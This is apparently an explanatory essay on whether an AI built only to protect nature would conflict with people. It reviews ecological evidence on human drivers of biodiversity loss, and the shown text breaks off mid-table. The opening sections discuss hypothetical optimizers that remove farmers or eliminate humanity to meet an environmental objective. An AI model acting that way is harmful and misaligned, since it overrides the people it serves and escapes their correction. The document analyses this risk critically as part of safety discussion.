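# Human activity as the main cause of ecological decline, and whether it sets a nature-protecting AI against people

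## The argument that a nature-protecting AI must collide with people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, once described on BBC Radio 4 an imaginary climate control system with the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings, as Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*

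Russell's example is one form of a more general argument. People are the main cause of nature's decline, so an AI system built only to protect nature would identify them as a threat to its goal. If that is right, the goal itself would bring the system into conflict with humanity, even without malfunction or hostility. The argument combines a finding from ecology about how and why nature is declining with an idea from AI theory about how a machine with a goal chooses what to do.

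### Objectives and optimizers

AI researchers use the word "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including people, robots, companies and thermostats. An agent's objective is the standard for judging which outcomes are better. For a machine, this is usually a number. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the legal duty to regulate AI, quotes a definition of the "objective function" as a numerical function that measures the outcome its designers want and by which the system chooses its actions. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this arrangement, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the standard model of AI.

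To optimize an objective is to pick the action with the best expected score. The system lists the outcomes an action might have, multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected score of action *a* = sum over outcomes *s* of P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P is a probability and U is the objective. As an invented example, suppose U measures the condition of a river valley in points, and the system compares two plans. The first pays farmers to turn low fields back into wetland, with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise no change, so its expected gain is 9. The second removes the farms altogether, with a 50 per cent chance of gaining 30 points, so its expected gain is 15. The system picks the second plan, and its calculation does not include what the farmers lose.

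The farmers can still affect the system's choice. If their resistance cuts the second plan's chance of success to 20 per cent, its expected gain drops to 6 and the system switches to paying them, although it gives their welfare no more weight than before. The designers could also add a penalty of 20 points to the system's objective for forcing people off their land, which would lower the second plan's expected gain to minus 5 at its original odds.

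An environmental optimizer is an AI system that ranks outcomes only by the condition of nature and picks the actions it expects to score best. It is the valley system without the penalty, extended to the whole planet. No such system exists outside thought experiments. It is usually contrasted with a system that has an arbitrary goal, meaning one whose definition mentions neither people nor anything people are already damaging. The standard example is making paperclips. People may get in the way of a paperclip maker, but they have not caused a decline in paperclips as they have in nature.

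Researchers who want AI to serve nature have mostly proposed something milder than an environmental optimizer. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues for "planet-centered AI", a design philosophy that treats the limits of ecosystems as constraints on every stage of a system's development and counts humans as part of the Earth system. Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, sketches a hypothetical AI that balances many objectives under the minimal rule that it must not harm the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth. Korecki mentions the worry that an AI might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere. He answers that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the whole also protects them. This protection is weak, because he also accepts that organisms kill one another as a normal part of the biosphere's cycles, and a rule that allows some organisms to die for the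 sake of the whole does not obviously exempt humans.

The same worry appears in experimental work. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) describes simulated communities of AI agents with competing values, and lists among the potential outputs agents that treat removing or sharply curtailing humanity as the "optimal" way to preserve ecosystems. This is an expectation written into the experiment's design, so it is not evidence of how agents behave.

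### Biodiversity, IPBES and drivers

Biodiversity is the variety within species, between species and among ecosystems. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the main authority on its condition worldwide. Governments founded IPBES in 2012 on the model of the UN's climate panel. It had 153 member states in February 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), though the United States had announced it intended to withdraw.

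IPBES's guide to producing assessments explains that independent experts volunteer to review and weigh published research, along with indigenous and local knowledge, and that their findings are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. IPBES does no primary research itself. According to its *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services*, about 150 experts and 350 contributing authors worked on the 2019 global assessment and analysed more than 15,000 publications.

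According to the same IPBES guide, governments approve an assessment's short summary for policymakers line by line, with lead authors in the room to defend the science, but only "accept" the long technical chapters, whose content remains the authors' responsibility. Line-by-line approval can be slow. In February 2026, delegates worked for five days on the summary of an assessment of business and biodiversity and disagreed over matters such as the wording on trade-distorting subsidies, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

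States with large farming and fishing industries approved a text that names those industries' activities among the causes of decline, even though they would have had reason to soften it. Their approval adds nothing to the scientific evidence. The second global assessment is not due until 2028, so the 2019 text is still the standard reference.

IPBES calls a cause of change a "driver". In the argument about AI, a direct driver is a human pressure that acts on living things without a further step, such as clearing a forest. An indirect driver is a social cause that works through direct drivers, such as population, consumption, technology or policy. When a company fells a forest to sell the timber abroad, the felling is the direct driver, and the foreign demand that made it profitable is an indirect one. *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report* (Díaz, Settele and colleagues,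 2019) names five direct drivers as having the largest global impact over the past 50 years: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change, pollution and invasive alien species.

Their own use of the term is a little wider and includes natural direct drivers, such as volcanic eruptions and prolonged drought, and human actions that help nature, such as restoring a habitat. Both matter to the argument, which depends on how much of the damage people cause and on whether everything people do to nature counts as damage.

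### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The system ranks outcomes by the condition of nature alone.
2. Human activity is the main cause of the decline in that condition.
3. Changing human activity is therefore among the most effective ways to improve it.
4. People need or value those activities and will resist the change.
5. No available arrangement gives both sides enough.

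Conclusion: conflict between the system and people is built in.

The premises are easier to assess one at a time because they rest on different kinds of support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, in arguments for catastrophic AI risk generally, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

Premise 1 assumes a particular design. It fails if the designers give the system a second aim, a rule against harming people, or doubt about its own objective. Russell prefers the last. He thinks the standard model is a mistake, and proposes machines that are uncertain what people want, learn it from how people behave, and have reason to let people switch them off. A different objection comes from Pérez-Ortiz, who counts biodiversity conservation among "wicked" problems, in which people contest the objectives and there is no well-defined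 optimum, so there may be no single condition of nature to rank outcomes by. This is a good reason not to build an environmental optimizer, but it weakens the argument less, because an optimizer needs only some number to maximize, and designers can choose a bad one.

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it has the strongest support of the five premises. It would be false of the living world if natural causes were doing most of the damage. It could also fail for a particular AI system if the metric chosen to represent nature did not capture the damage people do.

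The "therefore" in premise 3 does not always hold, because removing the cause of a loss is not always the best way to repair it. Ending hunting, for example, does not bring back an extinct species. The premise fails wherever direct repair achieves far more than any change in what people do. *Pervasive human-driven decline of life on Earth*, a journal review of the assessment's findings by Díaz, Settele and colleagues, mentions island ecosystems that are recovering after people eradicated invasive mammals. Overall, though, the review supports the premise. Díaz and colleagues judge that acting on the direct drivers is necessary but insufficient, and that reversing the decline also requires changing the economic, social and political causes behind them.

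That judgement sharpens the conflict, because a system looking for effective interventions would look beyond forest clearance and fishing to consumption, trade and population, which are much closer to how people choose to live. The 2019 summary by Díaz and colleagues lists "total consumption and waste" and even "visions of a good life" among the points where effort yields exceptionally large effects. But "changing human activity" could mean anything from setting a fishing quota to removing the fishers, and premise 3 does not specify which. The interventions in the summary are laws, incentives and education, all of which depend on people's cooperation.

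The fourth premise has two parts, need and resistance. People clearly need at least some of the activities in question. More than 2 billion people rely on wood fuel for their primary energy, and forestry provides about 13.2 million jobs, according to Díaz and colleagues. They also expect people with interests vested in the status quo to oppose far-reaching change, though they think this opposition can be overcome. Later evidence suggests that even changes governments have agreed on come slowly. Fewer than half of the national biodiversity targets that countries had assessed by October 2026 were on track, and far fewer countries had committed to cutting harmful subsidies than to promoting positive incentives, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Some of this is probably due to a lack of money and capacity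 rather than resistance. Premise 4 fails if people can get the same goods in a less damaging way at no greater cost, or if they come to want the change themselves.

Premise 5 is the most vulnerable, because a single workable arrangement that both sides would prefer to a fight would refute it. The system's payments to farmers in the river valley were one such arrangement. For the planet as a whole, Díaz and colleagues state that people can conserve and restore nature while meeting other goals such as food, energy and health, provided societies change fundamentally. Their journal review is more cautious about timing, and describes a world that meets many of its biodiversity and sustainability targets as "not—yet—beyond reach".

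Still, that evidence shows only that a world with people in it could reach the levels of protection that governments set for themselves. Whether those levels would be enough for an environmental optimizer depends on its objective. A system that only had to reach an agreed target might have no further conflict with people once the target was met, but one that counted every further gain as an improvement could still raise its score by turning farmland into forest.

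### What kind of conflict

The conclusion is narrower than Russell's example suggests. A built-in conflict of aims need not lead to violence, let alone extinction. An environmental optimizer with no power to act might at worst publish unwelcome advice. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone predicting graver outcomes must separately explain how the system would gain the means to do large-scale harm, and why people would fail to stop it or to recover.

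"Built in" also needs a more exact meaning, since conflicts differ in how deep they go:

- An incidental conflict comes from accident, error or a poor plan, and goes away when someone corrects these.
- A structural conflict follows from the aims of both sides together with lasting facts about the world.
- A necessary conflict follows from the aims alone, whatever the facts.

Russell's climate system could be a case of the first kind, since its designers may have forgotten to mention people. The five premises are meant to establish the second kind. They cannot establish the third, because premises 2, 3 and 5 are claims about the world as it is. If people could feed and power themselves without taking anything from other living things, the same two sets of aims might never conflict.

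## What the evidence says about the causes of ecological decline

Premise 2 of the argument, that human activity is the main cause of nature's decline, combines two claims. The first is that nature is declining, and the second is that people do more of the damage than natural causes such as drought, disease and volcanic eruptions. The best-known evidence is IPBES's ranking of the direct drivers of decline. It supports the second claim less directly than it seems to, because the researchers compared human pressures only with one another.

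### The IPBES ranking

Díaz and colleagues put the five direct drivers in this order of worldwide impact over the past 50 years:

1. Changes in land and sea use, such as turning forest into cropland, pasture or plantations.
2. Direct exploitation of organisms, such as fishing, logging and hunting.
3. Climate change.
4. Pollution.
5. Invasive alien species, which people carry to new places, on purpose or by accident, and which then spread there.

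Land use change is the main driver of ecological decline on land and in fresh water. In the sea, the main driver is direct exploitation, mostly fishing. In all three settings, the top two drivers together account for more than half of the impact. Climate change had already caused some extinctions by 2019, but Díaz and colleagues judged that it was not yet the most important driver globally.

The assessment's most quoted figure is that about 1 million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction. "Threatened" here covers the categories Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered on the Red List, the inventory of extinction risk that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains. In the groups that specialists have assessed, about 25 per cent of species are threatened on average, although the share may be as low as 10 per cent for insects, by far the largest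 group. The figure of 1 million extends these shares to species that nobody has assessed, so it is approximate.

Known losses are much smaller. Since 1500, people have driven 705 vertebrate species and 571 plant species to confirmed or presumed extinction. But nature can decline a long way without species going extinct. Around 85 per cent of the world's wetland area has disappeared since the 1700s, according to Díaz and colleagues, and ecological communities on land have lost an average of more than 20 per cent of their original biodiversity. Wild mammals together weigh less than a quarter of what they did before many of the largest ones died out in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

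### How the researchers reached the order

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues published the method behind the ranking in 2022, three years after the assessment. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, they explained how they had reviewed the literature for IPBES and then analysed the results statistically. Scientists study climate change more often than any other driver, so counting papers would measure scientific attention more than damage. To avoid this bias, the team used only studies that compared at least two of the five drivers.

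The team's database searches in September 2018 found 45,162 potentially useful studies. The team could not examine them all within IPBES's timetable, so it took the most promising results for each indicator of biodiversity and screened the titles, keywords and abstracts of 3,822 studies. It read 575 in full and kept 163. Most of these only ranked the drivers by importance, without quantifying the damage each had done.

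The team compared the drivers in each study's ranking two at a time. In each pair, the more important driver scored 1 and the other 0, and a tie gave both 0.5. The team also weighted studies by geographic scale, with 1 for a local study, 3 for a regional one, 7 for a continental one and 15 for a global one. A further weight stopped heavily studied indicators, such as the Red List, from dominating the result.

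Finally the team combined the comparisons into a dominance score for each driver. When every pair of drivers has met at least once, the score comes to a simple sum: the share of comparisons the driver won against each rival, added up over all its rivals. With five drivers it can run from 0 to 4. Here is an invented example with three drivers, where the maximum is 2:

- A regional study (weight 3) ranks land use first, exploitation second and pollution third.
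- A local study (weight 1) ranks exploitation above land use.
- Another regional study (weight 3) ranks pollution above exploitation.

Land use receives 3 of the 4 units of weight against exploitation, a share of 0.75, and all 3 units against pollution, a share of 1. Its score is the sum of these shares, 1.75. Exploitation has a share of 0.25 against land use and 0.5 against pollution, for a score of 0.75. Pollution has a share of 0 against land use and 0.5 against exploitation, for a score of 0.5.

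In this example, land use scores more than twice as high as exploitation, but it does not necessarily do twice the damage, because a driver that narrowly wins every comparison gets the same score as one that wins them all by a wide margin. The actual scores were as follows.

| Direct driver | Place in the IPBES list | Place in Jaureguiberry and colleagues | Dominance score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
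| Land and sea use change | 1 | 1 | 2.83 (2.32 to 3.09) |
| Direct exploitation | 2 | 2 | 2.46 (2.18 to 2.82) |
| Pollution | 4 | 3 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.40) |
| Climate change | 3 | 4 | 1.53 (1.11 to 2.01) |
| Invasive alien species | 5 | 5 | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.43) |

The gap between the first two drivers could easily be due to chance, but both rank ahead of climate change and invasive species by more than chance would readily explain. Pollution and climate change are in the opposite order from the IPBES list, which was based on a summary of the evidence without this statistical analysis. The intervals for those two drivers overlap considerably, so their order is uncertain.

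Nearly 30 per cent of the head-to-head comparisons contradicted the overall order, and every driver came first in some studies. In the sea, climate change ranked second, after exploitation. The order also depended on what the researchers measured. Climate change ranked last as a cause of change in population sizes but first as a cause of change in which species live together in a place. There were fewer studies from Africa than from other regions, and far more on vertebrates than on plants or invertebrates.

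### Whether the order matters

Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, argued that global rankings like this one have little use in conservation and might mislead policymakers. The order of threats changes with the place, the period and the kind of species. Invasive species have been the main cause of extinctions since 1500 in several large groups, especially on islands, but habitat loss is the main threat to species now at risk. Large vertebrates are more likely to suffer from overexploitation, and small ones from habitat loss or pollution.

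Bellard and colleagues also object to treating the threats separately. About 80 per cent of species face more than one, so dealing with the top threat may not be enough to save them. Bellard and colleagues would prefer researchers to rank conservation actions by their likely benefits. Jaureguiberry and colleagues accept that the order of the threats varies, but see this as a reason to draw on evidence from many settings, as they did.

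The dispute over which cause ranks first hardly matters for premise 2, because every candidate is a human pressure. It matters more for premise 3, the claim that changing human activity is among the most effective ways to improve nature's condition. To choose between actions, an environmental optimizer would need estimates of how much each would achieve, which a ranking of causes does not provide.

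### Human causes against natural ones

A more basic limit of the ranking is that Jaureguiberry and colleagues compared human causes only with one another. Land use change could have ranked first even if volcanic eruptions had caused nine-tenths of all recent losses, because the ranking did not include eruptions. The comparison with natural causes has to come from other research. Some studies compare extinctions today with extinctions before people had much influence, and others compare places under human pressure with similar places that are not.

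Species go extinct even without human influence, at what biologists call the background rate. They usually express it in extinctions per million species-years, where a species-year is one species existing for one year. At a rate of 1, a group of 10,000 species would lose about one species per century.

In *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*, Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015) used this measure to estimate how many vertebrate species would have gone extinct since 1900 at the background rate. The IUCN had assessed 39,223 vertebrate species, which over 114 years gives about 4.47 million species-years. They assumed a background rate of 2 extinctions per million species-years, so they expected about 9 extinctions. The Red List recorded 198, or 22 times the expected number. Including species that survive only in captivity or are possibly extinct, the total was 477, or 53 times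 the expected number.

These multiples depend heavily on the background rate, which researchers have to estimate from incomplete evidence such as fossils. Ceballos and colleagues deliberately chose a high rate, which makes current extinctions look less unusual. A team led by Jurriaan de Vos and Stuart Pimm estimated a rate of only 0.1 and concluded that extinctions are now about 1,000 times more frequent than before humans existed (Brown University, 2014). At that rate, fewer than 0.5 vertebrate extinctions would be expected in the example, so the 198 recorded are more than 400 times the natural number. Díaz and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate, an increase of at least tens to hundreds of times. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* found no published estimate of the current extinction rate for marine species.

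The extinction rate has risen, probably by a lot, but that does not show what caused the rise. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) tested human and climatic explanations against each other. They used the most recent fossils or sightings of all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years to estimate when each one disappeared. Then they built models in which the extinction rate depended on a single factor, such as the number of people or the global temperature, and compared each model's simulated decline in the number of mammal species with the actual decline.

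The model that used human population density matched the record with 96 per cent accuracy. The temperature model was 63.6 per cent accurate, not significantly better than the 59.4 per cent for a model with a constant extinction rate. In a model that included both factors, human density had a clear effect and temperature did not.

The close match between human population and extinctions is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rose steeply towards the present, and anything else that rose in the same way might have matched just as well. The timing of extinctions in different places is more convincing. Andermann and colleagues found that extinctions increased in Australia between about 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, in North America between about 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, and in Madagascar within the past 5,000 years. In each case the increase overlapped with or followed people's arrival.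 A change in the global climate could have produced the same pattern only if it had affected each place at a different time. The Caribbean fits this pattern less well, because extinctions there may have begun to increase shortly before the earliest proposed date for people's arrival.

Other biologists think that talk of a mass extinction is exaggerated. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that had gone extinct since 1500, out of 22,760 with at least one species assessed by the IUCN. About three-quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands, and the losses peaked more than a century ago. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, the same researchers also studied 912 extinct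 species and found that invasive species on islands had caused most of the past extinctions used to forecast a mass extinction. The most important threat today is the destruction of natural habitats.

Wiens and Saban attribute the loss of hundreds of species to human impacts, but their work shows that premise 2 can be true of the past and the present for different reasons. Sailors who released rats on an island 300 years ago, for example, caused a loss that nobody alive can undo by behaving better. Only causes that are still active, or that people might start again, give an environmental optimizer a reason to change what people do now.

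Extinction rates are also a crude guide to what is happening in a particular forest or lake, so researchers compare disturbed sites with undisturbed ones. The largest such comparison, *The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025), drew on 2,133 publications covering 97,783 sites on land, in fresh water and in the sea. It compared sites under one of the five main human pressures with reference sites.

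Keck and colleagues could calculate the change in local diversity, meaning the number of species or other biological groups at a site, for 1,139 of their comparisons. They used the log-response ratio, the natural logarithm of the number at the impacted sites divided by the number at the reference sites. The average was −0.181, or about 17 per cent fewer species at the impacted sites, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 25 per cent. Pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects. Murphy and Romanuk (2013) found an average decline of 18.3 per cent in an earlier and much smaller analysis, *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances*.

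All five pressures also changed which species lived at a site. Keck and colleagues found no general trend towards living communities becoming more alike, though ecologists have long thought that human pressure has this effect because the same hardy species take over everywhere. Communities tended to become more alike across large areas but less alike across small ones.

About a third of the studies were experiments, in which researchers applied the pressure themselves, for example by adding a pollutant to some plots and not to others. A well-run experiment largely rules out natural causes for the difference, but some of these experiments probably used higher doses of pollution or disturbance than most real places experience. The remaining studies compared existing sites. Their evidence is weaker because the sites may have differed from the start, since farmers, for example, do not choose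 their fields at random. Fewer than 5 per cent of all the studies had measurements from both before and after the disturbance.

Site comparisons show what a pressure does where it is present. Their implications for the planet depend on how widespread such pressures are, and these pressures are nearly everywhere. Díaz and colleagues report that people have directly altered at least 70 per cent of the land surface. *Expansion and increase of human pressures on global land ecosystems* (2026) combined data on all five drivers into one index and found that pressure had grown on about 96 per cent of land between 1990 and 2020. The index measures the pressure itself, not its effect on living things, and one of the paper's referees thought several of its assumptions were too simple.

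None of these studies divides the whole decline into a human share and a natural share, but they use different methods, with different weaknesses, and their results all indicate a human cause. A natural cause could have produced the rise in extinctions, its timing on separate landmasses and the poorer state of disturbed sites only by an unusual coincidence. Premise 2 is therefore well supported, at least for losses of species and of local diversity.

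### What happens when researchers remove the threats in a model

Premise 3 needs a different kind of evidence, such as an estimate of how nature would fare without a given human pressure, or without any of them. Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, tried to estimate this for vertebrates. They used 3,129 population records from the Living Planet Database, a large collection of wildlife counts. The records came from 1,281 species, and each covered at least ten years between 1950 and 2019. The original source for each record had noted whether the population faced any of six threats: disease and the five direct drivers, with habitat loss standing for land and sea use.

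The team first estimated how fast populations grew or shrank under each threat alone. They then simulated removing a threat by deleting it from the model's description of each threatened population and calculating what the trend would have been without it. The last column of the table gives the improvement relative to the original trend, so 100 per cent would be just enough to halt a decline.

| Threat | Share of populations | Yearly trend under this threat alone (95% interval) | Improvement when removed |
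|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | +1.70% (−13.64 to +20.00) | |
| Exploitation | 30.6% | −0.85% (−15.47 to +15.43) | 81.62% |
| Habitat loss | 27.2% | −0.42% (−17.04 to +18.71) | 16.87% |
| Pollution | 7.2% | −1.79% (−17.51 to +17.05) | 6.94% |
| Climate change | 6.1% | −3.14% (−17.21 to +17.05) | "substantial" |
| Invasive species | 5.7% | −6.01% (−30.76 to +10.10) | 14.19% |
| Disease | 3.0% | −4.63% (−14.89 to +6.49) | 10.49% |
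| All threats together | | | 226.44% |

The order of severity is almost the reverse of the IPBES ranking. Populations that faced only habitat loss or exploitation declined most slowly on average, and those that faced invasive species declined fastest. Yet in the simulations, removing exploitation helped far more than removing invasive species did. Capdevila and colleagues attribute this to how common exploitation and habitat loss are, and how often they occur together with other threats. A mild threat to many populations can do more harm overall than a severe threat to a few. But how common the threats are cannot fully explain the results, since exploitation and habitat loss are about equally common in the data and removing exploitation helped almost five times as much as removing habitat loss. Presumably exploitation does more of its harm in combination with other threats.

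Removing any single threat was not enough to end the decline, but removing all of them turned the average decline into growth. The decline also ended when habitat loss and exploitation were removed together with either climate change or invasive species, but no other partial combination was enough. Capdevila and colleagues also checked whether threats make one another worse. In the global model, the effects of combined threats usually added up, and in the remaining cases the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Amphibians were an exception, with some threats doing more harm together than they would separately.

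These results give only very uncertain support to premise 3, which requires wildlife to recover when human pressures are removed. The interval for every threat in the table includes zero, so the data are compatible with growth as well as decline under each one. When Capdevila and colleagues looked only at records of 20 years or more, the apparent influence of the threats shrank towards zero, which they think is partly because threats come and go over long periods. The records did not include how severe a threat was. The team also say they did no causal analysis, so other factors may lie behind some of the trends, and they advise against using their results to rank threats.

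The simulation also removes threats rather than people, so it does not distinguish a strict catch limit from an end to fishing. It does not account for damage that outlasts its cause or for populations that depend on human help. Places that people have left offer better evidence of these effects.

### Whether most wildlife is declining at all

Some evidence also casts doubt on the other half of premise 2, that nature is declining. Daskalova, Myers-Smith and Godlee (2020), in *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends*, analysed 9,286 populations from the same Living Planet Database from 1970 to 2014. Of these, 15 per cent had declined, 18 per cent had increased and 67 per cent showed no net change. Amphibians were the only group with a clear overall decline, while birds, mammals and reptiles increased on average. Populations of species that faced more threats did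 not decline faster.

This last finding seems to contradict Capdevila and colleagues, who report that most populations under threat are declining or, at best, show no net change. One likely reason is that the two teams used different information about threats. Daskalova and colleagues used the Red List, which describes threats to a species worldwide. Hunting may threaten a species overall even if the monitored population lives safely in a reserve. Capdevila and colleagues knew which threats each population faced, but only for fewer than a third of the populations in the database.

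Daskalova and colleagues classed a population as having "no net change" when the uncertainty around its trend included zero. Some of these populations were probably stable, and others may have been changing too slowly or erratically for the data to show it. A starting date of 1970 also leaves out the destruction people had caused before then. A bay that had lost most of its fish by 1900 could show a flat trend since 1970 and still be badly depleted.

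Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that nature is collapsing everywhere. An environmental optimizer meant to keep the average monitored population at its 1970 level might have little to do, at least outside the amphibians. But if its goal were to restore the wetlands and large mammals of the distant past, it would be trying to reverse losses caused mostly by people.

### Whether climate change will become the leading driver

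Many ecologists expect the ranking of the drivers to change. Díaz and colleagues project that all five will continue to matter and that climate change will play a growing part. Bellard and colleagues write that researchers expect climate change to become a major threat in the near future. Jaureguiberry and colleagues call it probably the fastest-growing threat to biodiversity, but stress that other drivers still do more damage.

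It is harder to say whether climate change will become the main driver of biodiversity loss. The ranking by Jaureguiberry and colleagues cannot settle this, since they left out studies of future effects and could split few of the studies they used into earlier and later periods. Forecasts that climate change will overtake every other driver are also uncertain, because researchers have good measurements of how its effects have grown but nothing equally reliable for the less-studied drivers. Most models of future biodiversity focus on climate and land use and include little about how the two affect each other.

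Efforts to limit climate change can also increase the harm from land use. Most scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C rely on large areas of energy crops or new forest, which Díaz and colleagues expect to harm biodiversity and compete with food production. An AI system whose only goal was to limit warming might plant energy crops on species-rich grassland. One that optimized for biodiversity as a whole would have to weigh the loss of the grassland against the climate benefit.

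If climate change became the leading driver of ecological decline, people would still be the main cause, but changing their behavior would take longer to help. A fishing ban stops the catch on the day it takes effect. Warming would continue until people cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, and temperatures would stay high long afterward.

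## Which human activities do the damage, and whose they are

Saying that humans are the main cause of nature's decline can mean that certain activities do the damage, that there are too many people, or that people damage nature simply by existing. If certain activities are to blame, an environmental optimizer could leave people alone once they farmed, fished and built in other ways. If the problem is the number of people, having fewer would serve its goal. Having none would serve its goal only if every possible way of life did damage.

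The answer also matters for premise 4, that people need or value the damaging activities and will resist change, because people defend some activities much more strongly than others.

### What people get from the damage

Most of the damage is a by-product of supplying people with things they want, above all food. Crops and livestock use over a third of the world's land surface and nearly three-quarters of its available fresh water, according to Díaz and colleagues.

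Farmland covers 44 per cent of the world's habitable land (land that is not ice, desert or otherwise barren), according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). A thousand years ago the share was less than 4 per cent. Pasture and feed crops for livestock make up 80 per cent of farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish provide only 17 per cent of the world's calories and 38 per cent of its protein. Crops that people eat directly take up 16 per cent of farmland, and crops for biofuels, textiles and other non-food uses take up the remaining 4 per cent. The total is somewhat uncertain because researchers cannot always tell how much rangeland people use for grazing.

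Livestock also accounts for most of farming's effect on the climate. Díaz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions to clearing land, growing crops and fertilizing them, and three-quarters of that to animal-based food. Columbia Climate School's *The EAT–Lancet Commission on healthy, sustainable, and just food systems* (2025) gives a newer estimate of roughly 30 per cent for food systems as a whole.

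The effect on threatened species is harder to express as a share, since most species face several threats at once. Agriculture and aquaculture threaten 54.5 per cent of the 42,109 species at risk of extinction, according to a calculation from Red List data in a World Economic Forum article (2023). Those species would not necessarily be safe if farming stopped.

The other drivers also come from supplying things people use. Logging supplies timber and fuel, and mining supplies metals and energy. Mines occupy less than 1 per cent of the land, but they release highly toxic pollutants. Invasive species are mostly a side effect of trade and travel. Pollution comes partly from growing food. By 2008, fertilizer running off fields had created more than 400 oxygen-starved zones in the world's waters. But some pollution comes from failing to clean up. Díaz and colleagues report that people discharge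 over 80 per cent of the world's wastewater untreated.

### Population, affluence and technology

Most of the indirect drivers behind these activities have grown quickly. Since 1970 the world's population has doubled, consumption per person has risen by 45 per cent, and trade has grown about tenfold, according to Díaz and colleagues. People now extract more than three times as much living material from nature as they did then.

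The best-known way to relate these trends to environmental damage is a formula called IPAT:

impact = population × affluence × technology

Affluence is consumption or economic output per person. Technology is the impact of each unit of consumption, so cleaner methods make this number smaller. Suppose a government wants to halve its country's impact over a period in which the population grows by 20 per cent and affluence by 80 per cent. This growth alone would multiply impact by 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16. To halve impact instead, technology has to fall to 0.5 ÷ 2.16, or about 0.23 of its original value, which means each unit of consumption must do about 77 per cent less damage.

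Farming has already improved by that much. Engström and Kolk (2024), in *Projecting environmental impacts with varying population, affluence and technology using IPAT*, report that the area of cropland per unit of world economic output fell by about 77 per cent between the early 1960s and the mid-2000s. But output grew almost fivefold over the same period, so total cropland expanded by 16 per cent.

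This comparison probably overstates how much more efficient farming became. Rich people do not need many more calories than poor people, so the economy can grow much faster than the demand for food. Population roughly doubled over those years, so cropland per person fell by less than half.

The IPAT formula came out of a dispute over what causes environmental problems. Around 1970 the biologist Barry Commoner claimed that badly chosen technology caused 95 per cent of them. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren, then a doctoral student in physics and engineering, replied that the factors multiply one another, so the same dirty technology does more harm in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one. In his own scathing account of the dispute, *A Brief History of “IPAT”* (2018), Holdren insists that he and Ehrlich thought population, affluence and technology were all important and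 never blamed population alone.

The main criticism of IPAT is that its terms are not independent. If better farming makes meat cheaper, for instance, people may eat more of it, which cancels part of the gain. But some economists, following Ester Boserup, think that a growing population creates shortages that push people to invent more efficient methods. Ehrlich and Holdren had themselves warned in 1971 that population size and impact per person affect each other.

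Dietz and Rosa (1994), in *Rethinking the Environmental Impacts of Population, Affluence and Technology*, object that the formula cannot separate the contributions of the three factors. It assumes that each has a proportional effect, so no data could show otherwise. They proposed a version that researchers can test. In the form that Engström and Kolk use, it is

*I* = *a* × *P*^*b* × *A*^*c* × *T*^*d* × *e*

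where *a* sets the scale, *e* is random error, and researchers estimate the exponents from data. If *b* is 1, then 1 per cent more people means 1 per cent more impact. If it is 0, population makes no difference.

According to Engström and Kolk, most estimates of *b* are close to 1, which means that impact rises roughly in proportion to population, other things being equal. Impact usually rises less than proportionally with affluence. How much population will matter in future depends on the type of damage. Engström and Kolk argue that population and affluence will make relatively little difference to climate change if emissions per unit of output fall as far as many forecasts assume. They expect both to keep affecting land use, which has no comparable prospect of falling to zero.

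In the formula, halving the population, halving consumption per person and halving the damage per unit of consumption all have the same effect on impact, so it gives an environmental optimizer no reason to prefer cleaner farming to fewer people.

### Whose consumption it is

IPAT also uses averages, which are a poor guide to who causes the damage. It gives the same result for two countries with the same population and average consumption, even if everyone consumes equally in one and a small elite does most of the consuming in the other.

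Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping the global consumption within the planetary boundaries*, estimated the environmental footprints of people at different levels of spending in 168 countries, home to 98 per cent of the world's population. They combined household spending data for 2017 with a model of the world economy that traces each purchase back through its supply chain. The footprint of a person who buys a steak in Paris therefore includes the Brazilian pasture and the feed crops used to produce it. This matters because trade separates consumers from the damage their purchases cause. Díaz and colleagues note, for example, that the European Union, the United States and Japan together account for about 64 per cent of the world's fish imports by value.

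Tian and colleagues then compared the footprints with planetary boundaries, proposed limits on how far people can safely alter the processes that keep the Earth stable. They divided each limit equally among all people and calculated how far each group exceeded its share.

| Boundary | World total relative to the limit | Top 10% of consumers' share of overshoot | Bottom 50%'s share of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
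| Climate change | 298% above | 51% | 1.8% |
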